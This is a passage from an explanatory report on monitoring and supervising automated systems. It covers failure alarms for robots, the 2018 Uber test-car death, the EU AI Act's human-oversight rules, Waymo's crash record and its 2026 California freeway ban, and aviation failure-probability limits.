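Luo and colleagues tested their alerts on driving data from Boston and Singapore, using 50 to 70 dangerous situations for calibration. With a target miss rate of 5%, the system stayed within the target and raised alerts in fewer than 1% of safe situations. A second system predicted when a robot would fail to grasp an object. It missed 5% of failures with 11% false alarms, or 10% of failures with 4% false alarms. When Luo and colleagues replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate still stayed within the target, but the system raised an alarm in at least 90% of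 safe cases.

Misses may still cluster. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to a driver who faces danger once, but more to a company with a large fleet, where many alerts could fail at once. In their driving data, misses did not cluster much.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a person's judgement to define danger. It bounds the chance that the system gives no warning when the person would have raised an alert. If 20% of runs go wrong and the system misses at most 10% of these, at most 2% of all runs go wrong without a warning.

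### Does the alarm come in time?

In many tests, an alarm can count as correct even if it comes late. *EgoOddball* compares monitors with a simple timer that raises an alarm when a run has lasted longer than nearly all successful ones. It scores them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raise no alarm. For the chair-pushing robot, the timer scored 0.90 and the versions of STAC between 0.75 and 0.85. GPT-4o scored 0.95, but with 20 runs its lead over the timer is inconclusive. On a simulated pushing task, the timer scored 0.97 and a published monitor 0.71.

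The timer works only because failed runs last longer, so it can alert an operator to a stuck robot but can't warn that something is about to fall. Average alarm times can also mislead. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) averages them only over the failures the monitor catches, so a monitor can look faster if it misses the slow failures. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses a better reference point, the moment when a human annotator sees the failure begin. *ReAP* predicts the risk of a proposed action before the robot carries it out, which could leave more time to respond.

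In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested whether failing runs of a simulated robot arm could still be rescued. They restored the simulator to saved points in 66 failed runs and tried again from there. Only 14 runs had a point from which the policy would probably have succeeded if left to continue. A scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, released the object and moved back, raised this to 34. The last such point typically came at step 64 of 220. A monitor that checked for lack of progress detected 88% of the failures, but on average at step 133.

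They also calculated whether stopping and restarting the robot after an alarm was worthwhile. In their example, 13.7% of runs failed, and a restart counted as a loss of ten times the running time of a typical success. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would have been worth using only if its false-alarm rate was below about 3%. The limit for the progress monitor was 1%, but its actual rate was 7%. Across 15 comparisons, no real monitor clearly reduced the total loss compared with never intervening. However, every failure in these tests was a harmless time-out, and far more false alarms are justified when a robot can injure someone.

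### When one run in 10,000 goes wrong

False alarms become a bigger problem as failures become rarer. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 goes wrong, and a monitor catches 95% of these failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other runs. In a million runs:

- 100 go wrong, and the monitor catches 95 of them;
- 999,900 go well, and the monitor raises an alarm in 9,999 of them.

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about 1 in 106. Luo and colleagues' bound on misses is the same whether danger is common or rare, but it does not limit the share of alarms that are false.

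A fleet that makes 10,000 runs a day would produce about 101 alarms a day. At five minutes each, they would take one person more than eight hours, for roughly one real failure a day. People also tend to lose vigilance when nearly every alarm is false. Making the monitor less sensitive reduces the work but lets more failures through, as in this illustration for the same fleet:

| Failures caught | False-alarm rate | Alarms per day | Real alarms | Missed failures per year |
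|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 101 | 1 in 106 | 18 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 11 | 1 in 14 | 73 |
| 50% | 0.01% | 1.5 | 1 in 3 | 183 |

The right threshold depends on how much harm a failure would do. At the most sensitive setting, the operator accepts about 105 false alarms, each a needless stop, for each failure caught. Preventing one failure could plausibly be worth that many stops for a robot that could start a fire, but not for one that might put a toy on the wrong plate.

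A second check can increase the share of alarms that are real without making the first monitor less sensitive. If another monitor with the same error rates examined only the runs that the first had flagged, the fleet would have about two alarms a day, and nearly half would be real. The pair would catch 90% of failures. This calculation assumes that the two monitors err independently, but monitors that use the same camera may both react to the same harmless shadow.

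Average workloads also understate the number of staff needed, because alarms can cluster. If rain or a faulty software update sets off alarms on 50 robots at once, one helper who spends five minutes on each would take about four hours to reach the last one. Remote staff who assist robotaxis can face similar surges, with vehicles waiting in traffic.

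## The 2018 Uber test-car death and the limits of human supervision

A car at 45 mph can't stop and wait for an answer as a kitchen robot can, so companies that test self-driving cars often put a person in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when necessary. This arrangement failed in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

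### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own driving system, with radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance by laser). The system classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted the object's path from its type and previous positions. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the previous positions. It also did not account for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk, as Herzberg did.

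| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected Herzberg; the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar detected an unknown object, which the system expected to stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 | The classification switched repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would continue along the next lane |
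| 1.5 | 43.8 | The system saw an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The system saw a bicycle directly in its path, recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ended; the system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator turned the steering wheel |

The operator looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

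Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. The delay applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. For one second the system held back while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to act, without alerting her. It then braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it slowed gently and sounded the alert.

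The delay probably mattered less than it might seem. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. If it had braked immediately within its own two limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, or about 23 mph with the faster build-up of braking that Uber allowed after the crash. The system lost far more time earlier, when it took 4.4 seconds after detecting Herzberg to recognise the emergency. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her.

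The Volvo also had automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

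### The operator, the company and the regulators

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest look down, on the same stretch of road 23 minutes earlier, lasted 26.5 seconds. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and respond. The investigators ruled out fatigue and inexperience. The operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's training used dummies to simulate jaywalkers.

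Uber's failings contributed to the crash. It had no safety department and no adequate plan for operators who stopped paying attention, although it had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. Each car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the video. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one, while General Motors' Cruise still used two (Fortune, 2019). This let Uber run more test cars, but the remaining operator also had to log events on a tablet, which meant looking away from the road.

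The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration invited developers to submit safety reports but neither required nor evaluated them. Only 16 developers had submitted one by the time of the investigation, while 62 held permits to test in California. Arizona required a written statement from companies testing cars with nobody inside, but nothing comparable for cars with an operator. The NTSB listed the state's weak oversight as a further factor, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. It recommended that Arizona make companies apply for permission to test and explain how they would deal with inattentive operators.

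### Why supervisors get worse at stepping in

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before self-driving cars. She considered industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a person takes over when something goes wrong. The person's manual skills fade because the computer does the work. The person also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to form. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one. The operator also needs more skill than usual when taking over, because the plant is behaving strangely.

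Bainbridge also cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. She concludes that rare faults need an automatic alarm, though someone must then notice if the alarm fails. For failures that develop within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response. If none is possible and a failure would be unacceptable, she would not build the plant. In Tempe, Uber instead relied on the operator to handle the emergencies that left the least time to respond.

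The NTSB attributes the operator's behaviour to automation complacency, the tendency to check a system less when it seldom fails. Researchers have also found this tendency in air traffic control and in simulated industrial monitoring. Declining vigilance doesn't fully explain her behaviour, since her phone was streaming before the car reached a public road. It is impossible to tell from one crash how much was complacency and how much was a deliberate breach of the rules. She could still respond to an alarm. Nineteen minutes before the crash, she took control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging.

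### How quickly people take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average time from a warning or a visible hazard to the driver's first intervention, such as steering or braking, was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which drivers had a 60-second countdown and most had no reason to hurry.

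Comparisons within studies show which conditions matter most:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Doing a visual task without holding a device | +0.29 s |
| Having more time available | +1.35 s |
| Receiving a takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |

At 44 mph, a driver who takes 2.72 seconds to respond and then brakes as hard as the Volvo can needs a warning about 3.8 seconds before impact to stop in time. Uber's alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. In the simulation, Volvo's system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, which is also too late for this driver to stop. The automatic braking usually had enough time.

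The average response times are probably too low, because nearly all the studies used driving simulators and the averages left out anyone who didn't respond at all. Collisions depend on the slowest responses, and Zhang and colleagues say their analysis can't show how much time is enough. A fast response may also be a bad one, because some drivers under time pressure braked or steered dangerously.

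### When a human backup reduces risk

If a collision happens only when the controller fails and the person doesn't step in, then

P(collision) = P(controller fails) × P(person misses, given that the controller fails)

The second factor is the person's miss rate in the situations where the controller fails, which can differ greatly from the miss rate over a whole shift. Suppose a controller on its own would cause 100 collisions in a million miles. The easy 90% of the miles account for 20 of them, and the other 10%, on dark roads, account for 80. Three supervisors each miss 15% of hazards placed at random along the route:

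| Supervisor | Miss rate on easy roads | Miss rate on dark roads | Collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good everywhere | 15% | 15% | 15 |
| Worse in the dark | 10% | 60% | 50 |
| More alert in the dark | 16% | 6% | 8 |

Multiplying 100 by 15% gives the correct number of remaining collisions, 15, only for the first of the three supervisors, whose misses are independent of the controller's failures. The second supervisor does worse on the same roads as the controller, so more than three times as many collisions remain.

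Companies could measure the relevant miss rate by staging failures on a closed track. As with the kitchen robot's helper, 59 successes in a row would support an upper bound of 5% on that rate. But people who expect a failure are more alert than people who have watched a car drive itself for months, and in experiments people typically take over one second faster the second time than the first.

A better controller can also make the supervisor less attentive. If failures fall from 100 to 10 but the share the supervisor misses triples from 15% to 45%, collisions fall from 15 to 4.5. That is a 70% reduction, instead of the 90% expected with an equally attentive supervisor.

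A supervisor added as an extra safeguard reduces risk unless their interventions cause more harm than they prevent. Before the Tempe crash, one Uber operator avoided an oncoming vehicle but hit a parked car. A supervisor who replaces an automatic safeguard has to be better than it. Suppose automatic braking fails to prevent 15% of collisions, as in 3 of Volvo's 20 simulations, and a supervisor looks away 34% of the time but otherwise prevents every collision. Replacing automatic braking with the supervisor raises the share of collisions that still happen from 15% to 34%. Keeping both lowers it to about 5%, if their failures are independent.

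### What good supervision can achieve

The best reason to have a human supervisor is that people and software tend to make different mistakes. Uber's software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, which would have been obvious to an attentive driver. In a test under the same street lighting, a police officer driving slowly towards the site could see a stand-in for her from 637 feet away. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash.

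Uber's earlier record also looks fairly good, but it doesn't show how many collisions the operators prevented. The company listed 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over the year and a half before the fatal crash, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the test car. California requires companies to report how often an operator or the system itself ends self-driving mode, but the count is a poor measure of safety because a developer can reduce it by letting the system continue closer to its limits.

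After the crash, Uber made several changes to its supervision:

- Two people rode in each car, and the one in the driver's seat no longer had to log events.
- A camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.
- Nobody spent more than four hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a compulsory break after two. The previous limit was ten hours of driving.

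The NTSB concluded that the second person and the camera system begin to address the failures of oversight, but it had no miss rates from before and after the changes to compare. If two people each independently looked away 34% of the time, both would be looking away 12% of the time. But the same conversation could distract them both, though a colleague's presence may discourage either from watching television. The camera system's chime follows Bainbridge's advice to give the watcher an alarm. The system can detect a driver looking at a phone, but not one who is looking at the road and thinking about something else.

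Uber also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. At 25 mph a car can stop in about a third of the distance it needs at 44 mph, so a slow response is less likely to be fatal. Under Pennsylvania's 2018 guidance, a company testing above 25 mph had to use a second operator or give a single operator extra training.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, monitor it, interpret and disregard its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

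The Act also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system, which it calls automation bias. Being aware of this tendency helps little if people can't sustain their attention, and Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate or takeover time.

These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

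Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to self-driving cars. The Act leaves motor vehicles and aircraft to their own sector laws, though new rules under those laws must take the Act's requirements into account. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same category, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

### Does the duty add safety or only blame?

Critics argue that such duties can give a company someone to blame without making anyone safer. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that if a system causes harm, it will matter how far the overseer followed the instructions. An overseer with a manual and a stop button may therefore be blamed for a failure that few people would have caught.

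The aftermath in Tempe lends this some support. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had broken a clear rule, and looking at the road would probably have saved Herzberg. But Uber had left her as the only effective safeguard by deciding to use one operator, switch off Volvo's automatic braking and delay its own braking without alerting her.

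Defenders of the law can reply that it also places duties on companies. A company that left one unmonitored person to handle emergencies without a timely alert would struggle to show that its system allowed effective oversight. IAPP adds that oversight is not meant to address every risk. The Act has separate requirements for risk management, accuracy and robustness, so naming an overseer doesn't excuse a company from making the system itself safe.

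This reply is convincing only if regulators ask for evidence that the oversight works. A supervisor could have a training certificate and a stop button and still miss half of the controller's failures. Regulators could instead ask for the results of tests with staged failures, including some that the supervisor did not expect and some near the end of a shift.

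## Waymo's driverless record and its removal from freeways in 2026

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Less than five months later, California barred the cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard" to public safety. The 82% figure covers ordinary streets, so a fleet can achieve it while repeatedly making the same dangerous mistake on freeways.

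### Comparing the cars with human drivers

Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and the human ones from police records. It then adjusts the human rate in several ways:

- **Place.** The human rate comes from the counties where Waymo operates, with more weight on the areas where its cars drive most. The adjusted rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.
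- **Road type.** The benchmark leaves out freeways, where Waymo has too few miles for a comparison.
- **Unreported crashes.** Police never hear of about 32% of human injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate.
- **Vehicles per crash.** Waymo counts vehicles in crashes, not crashes. Otherwise a collision between two human drivers would count once against the mileage of both, while a Waymo's collision would count once against the mileage of one.

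The resulting rates are 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, or about 183 crashes instead of 1,024 over the same distance. Waymo's count includes crashes that were someone else's fault. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

Waymo treats crashes as random events with a constant average rate (a Poisson distribution). For a count of 183, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 157 to 212, which puts the reduction between 79% and 85%. There were 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death instead of 58, a reduction of 95%. The interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which puts that reduction between 85% and 99%.

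These intervals account for chance in Waymo's crash counts but not for errors in the benchmark. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the 82% reduction would drop to 74%. San Francisco contributes over half of the 1,024 expected crashes but only 30% of the miles, so the result depends heavily on its adjusted rate. If that rate were twice the true rate, the reduction would be 76%, and with both changes it would still be 64%. Crashes in which an airbag deployed provide a useful check because Waymo makes no correction for unreported ones, and the reduction for these is also 82%.

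The benchmark is average traffic, including drunk and distracted drivers. A careful, sober driver would be harder to beat, but nobody has good data on how many miles such drivers travel. Waymo also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS removed duplicate reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these over about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers. It had 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. The rate for all police-reportable crashes was 35% lower than for human drivers in San Francisco but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was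 small.

IIHS mainly criticizes the federal reporting system, which requires companies to report crashes but not miles. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. IIHS considers the system inadequate for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates also call Waymo's own data incomplete.

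### What 271 million miles can show about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has too few miles for one. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out the requirement in *Driving to Safety* (2016). US roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, a company that wanted to show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse would need

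2.996 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) = 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The US rate in 2024 was higher, at about 1.2, which lowers the requirement to 250 million miles.

Waymo has driven that far, but at least two fatal crashes have involved its cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck and killed the rider. Waymo's software didn't start either crash, but human death rates also include crashes that a driver did nothing to cause, so a fair comparison must include both.

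Each fatal crash raises the mileage needed:

| Fatal crashes on record | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.2 per 100 million, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 395 million |
| 2 | 525 million |
| 3 | 646 million |

With two fatal crashes, Waymo would need almost twice its current mileage to show that its fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about 3.3 deaths over Waymo's current mileage, and the difference between 3.3 and 2 could easily be chance. The comparison is also rough, because the national rate includes rural roads and freeways and counts deaths, not the vehicles involved.

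Measuring the death rate precisely would take far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating it to within 20% requires 8.8 billion miles, which is 32 times what Waymo had driven by June.

The indirect evidence on fatal crashes is better. If Waymo has 95% fewer serious crashes, it probably has fewer fatal ones too. Waymo also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Neither result rules out a rare but unusually deadly failure, such as driving into a road crew at 70 mph.

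### Old miles and new software

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many software versions. The company pools them because splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each subset, and it points out that safety researchers routinely pool data on different manufacturers' braking systems. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the effect of Waymo's service so far. But a strict zero-failure test starts again with every software update, so no version would ever have enough miles to pass it.

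Conservative Bayesian inference allows partial credit. A Bayesian assessor begins with beliefs about the failure rate, called a prior, and updates them as the miles accumulate. A complete prior is hard to justify, so in the conservative version the assessor commits to only one or two beliefs and assumes the least favourable prior consistent with them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied this to road testing in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

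Suppose the assessor wants to rule out a death rate above p. Before any driving, design reviews and simulation have made the assessor believe, with probability θ, that the rate is no higher than a much lower goal, g. The least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at g and the rest just above p, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most p is

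θ e^(−gn) / [θ e^(−gn) + (1 − θ) e^(−pn)]

Let p be 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and g a tenth of that. The table gives the mileage needed for 95% confidence:

| Belief θ before driving | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

Strong evidence from before deployment can therefore replace many miles, but a sceptical assessor needs more miles than Kalra and Paddock's formula requires. After a fatal crash, the assessor must also state the lowest believable rate. Otherwise the least favourable prior would put all of the probability θ at a rate of zero, which a single death rules out.

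The same caution applies to a software update. If an assessor is 95% sure that the old version meets the limit and 90% sure that the new one is at least as safe, the two doubts may add up, so confidence in the new version can be as low as 85%. More miles with the old version can raise this minimum to 90%, but raising it further requires better evidence about the change or miles with the new version.

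The same problem arises when the software moves to a new type of road. How much street miles count as evidence of safety on freeways depends on how confident the assessor is that the software is at least as safe on freeways as on streets. There is little reason to assume that it is, because freeways have ramps, lane closures and higher speeds.

### How Waymo approves a release

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes the company's approval process at a time when it had driven only 74,000 driverless miles. Waymo approves a specific version of its system for a specific operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, traffic and other conditions in which the company declares that the system may operate. In a new area, people first drive the cars. The software then drives with a trained operator on board, and the operator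 leaves only after a further review.

The reviewers look at hardware tests, driving behaviour and fleet operations. They judge behaviour by whether the cars avoid crashes, complete their trips and obey traffic rules. The evidence comes from hazard analysis, staged scenarios and large simulations based on recorded drives. The final decision also relies on engineering judgement. After release, a field safety programme collects problem reports from employees, passengers and the public. A Safety Board of senior executives settles the most important questions.

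*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the tests. Waymo simulates a road user doing something surprising, such as running a red light, and compares its software's response with that of a model driver who is sober and always has their eyes on the danger. No real person is always that attentive. In reconstructions of fatal crashes where the model driver had to respond to somebody else's mistake, it prevented 84% of the risk of serious injury.

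Waymo's software must do at least about as well as the model in each group of similar scenarios. Kusano and colleagues warn that a good overall result can otherwise hide poor performance with, for example, one type of road user. The scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur, so the test doesn't produce a crash rate. It also covers only dangers that another road user creates, so a row of cones across a lane would need a different test. Waymo's robotaxis did not use freeways at the time.

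Waymo now checks every candidate release against approval guidelines, with acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving behaviour and its operation. A separate review examines whether this process is adequate. It uses a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. After release, Waymo uses its crash statistics to check these decisions, but says the statistics are not meant to determine what is safe enough.

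Waymo can also restrict the conditions in which its cars operate when it finds a fault. In 2026 it discovered that its cars might slow down for a flooded high-speed road and then drive into the water. It tightened the weather limits and updated the maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA's recall notice. But such a limit works only if the car detects the condition or the company knows about it.

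### Who helps a car with no driver?

When a Waymo car meets a situation it can't interpret, it can ask a remote-assistance worker for information or advice. Webb and colleagues state that the software still does all the driving and that Waymo does not operate its cars by remote control. Waymo says an independent audit found the remote-assistance programme in line with industry best practice.

In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that it had about 70 remote-assistance workers on duty at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars. If every car were in service, each worker would cover about 43 cars and could give each one about 1.4 minutes an hour. Waymo said the typical one-way connection delay was about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. These figures exclude the time a worker needs to look at the scene and understand it. At 70 mph, a car travels more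 than 300 metres in ten seconds.

This arrangement resembles the kitchen robot that calls a person when its uncertainty is high, and it has the same weakness, because nothing prompts a car to request help when it mistakes a closed lane for an open one. In May, a passenger told a local television station that he and his fiancée felt "completely helpless" after their car entered a closed Bay Area freeway lane. He said the car accelerated to about 70 mph towards what looked like trucks, and nobody answered when they called (The Washington Times, 2026).

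### From the first closures to the freeway ban

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The first failures appeared within six months:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six separate events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee begins reviewing these events and then restricts freeway driving |
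| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into closed freeway lanes |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return to freeways with new software |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to get past highway patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic in San Francisco |
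| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymo cars from all its freeways |
| By 17 November | Waymo suspends driverless freeway trips in its other markets |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes for the spring events. Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone. Others gave too much priority to avoiding a different freeway hazard and drove between the cones. According to the amended filing, the June update improved recognition, gave construction zones more priority and made cars slow down if they detected they might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and enabled more remote assistance for cars that entered a zone anyway.

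Waymo returned to freeways gradually, starting on 25 June according to the filing, or in late July according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Its cars were entering closures again within about four months of either date.

The event on 6 November instead involved a traffic break, in which police cars drive slowly ahead of traffic to hold it back. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down. The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles for cars that detected they might be in a construction zone, but police can hold back traffic anywhere.

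Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) made its decision because Waymo's vehicles repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment. Waymo can return once it shows that it has corrected the problem. The company also suspended driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which the order did not require. It continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which brings back the onboard supervision that driverless operation was meant to replace.

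One of Waymo's two November recalls concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover all 4,488 driverless vehicles. At the end of November, Waymo had no final fix for the freeway problem. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) links that problem to 11 entries into closed lanes.

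### How both records can be true

The crash statistics could hardly have revealed this problem, because the benchmark excludes freeways and a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything is not counted as a crash. Even if the benchmark had included freeways and all 13 known entries in April and May had injured someone, the reduction in injury crashes would only have dropped from 82% to 81%.

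Failures of this kind also repeat, because cars with the same software may well all make the same mistake. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars misread the same confusing row of cones, which seven human drivers would probably not all have done.

According to the DMV, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles within their operational design domain. The cars were therefore failing in conditions that their declared domain was supposed to include, so their verified operating region on freeways was smaller than the declared domain.

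The car was the first layer that could have detected the problem, but it either missed the closure or treated it as the lesser danger. Remote assistance had little chance to help because it mostly relies on the car to request it. Waymo's Field Safety Committee did notice the problem. It met the day after the five Phoenix events of 19 April and the day after the Bay Area events, and restricted freeway driving both times. Responding within a day is fast for a committee, but too slow to protect a worker standing behind the cones. The committee also misjudged the remedy, and Waymo sent the cars back with a fix that did not work well enough.

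### Why California acted before anyone was hurt

The state provided an outer layer of oversight and could act on a pattern that the inner layers had failed to stop. It acted six days after the entries on Route 101, although Waymo reported no injuries or collisions there.

The absence of injuries is weak evidence that these events carried little risk. If all 11 entries behind the November recall ended without injury, the zero-failure formula shows only that the chance of injury per entry was at most 24%, at 95% confidence. Even that bound is optimistic, because several cars entered the same closure under similar conditions. Waiting for an injury before acting could have led to a death, because road workers on foot have almost no protection from a car at freeway speed.

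In June, Waymo based its case for returning to freeways on its new software and procedures. The November entries also showed the DMV that these were inadequate, and a record on city streets, however good, doesn't change that.

In Waymo's defense, it found the spring failures itself, recalled the software and stopped freeway trips in states that had not asked it to. Keeping the cars off freeways also makes trips longer, and some passengers will choose a human driver, who is more likely to be in an injury crash on city streets. Banning the cars from every road in California would probably have caused more injuries than it prevented. The DMV barred them only from freeways, and Waymo still provides more than half a million trips a week on other roads.

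At least 16 entries into closures in seven months make it harder to accept Waymo's description of the events as "largely isolated incidents", which Potter quotes. The DMV's announced conditions for a return to freeways set no maximum failure rate, but the same arithmetic could be used to set a test. To show with 95% confidence that a car wrongly enters at most one closure in a thousand, Waymo's cars would need to handle 2,995 different closures correctly in a row, in simulation or with a specialist on board.

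## Civil aviation's one-in-a-billion standard

California set no maximum failure rate for Waymo, but airliner makers have worked with such limits for decades. The worse the effect of a failure, the rarer the failure must be. One that could kill several people must have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. No realistic amount of testing can show that a learned controller alone meets this limit. A maker who wanted to use one in a critical role would need to add a monitor and a fallback, and to show that the three together meet it.

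### What the limits apply to

The United States and Europe use nearly identical classes. They appear in FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, and in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, part of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's specifications for large aeroplanes:

| Severity | Typical effect | Required likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
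|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or a much busier crew; possibly injuries | Remote | 10^-5 or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins; serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 10^-7 or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10^-9 or less |

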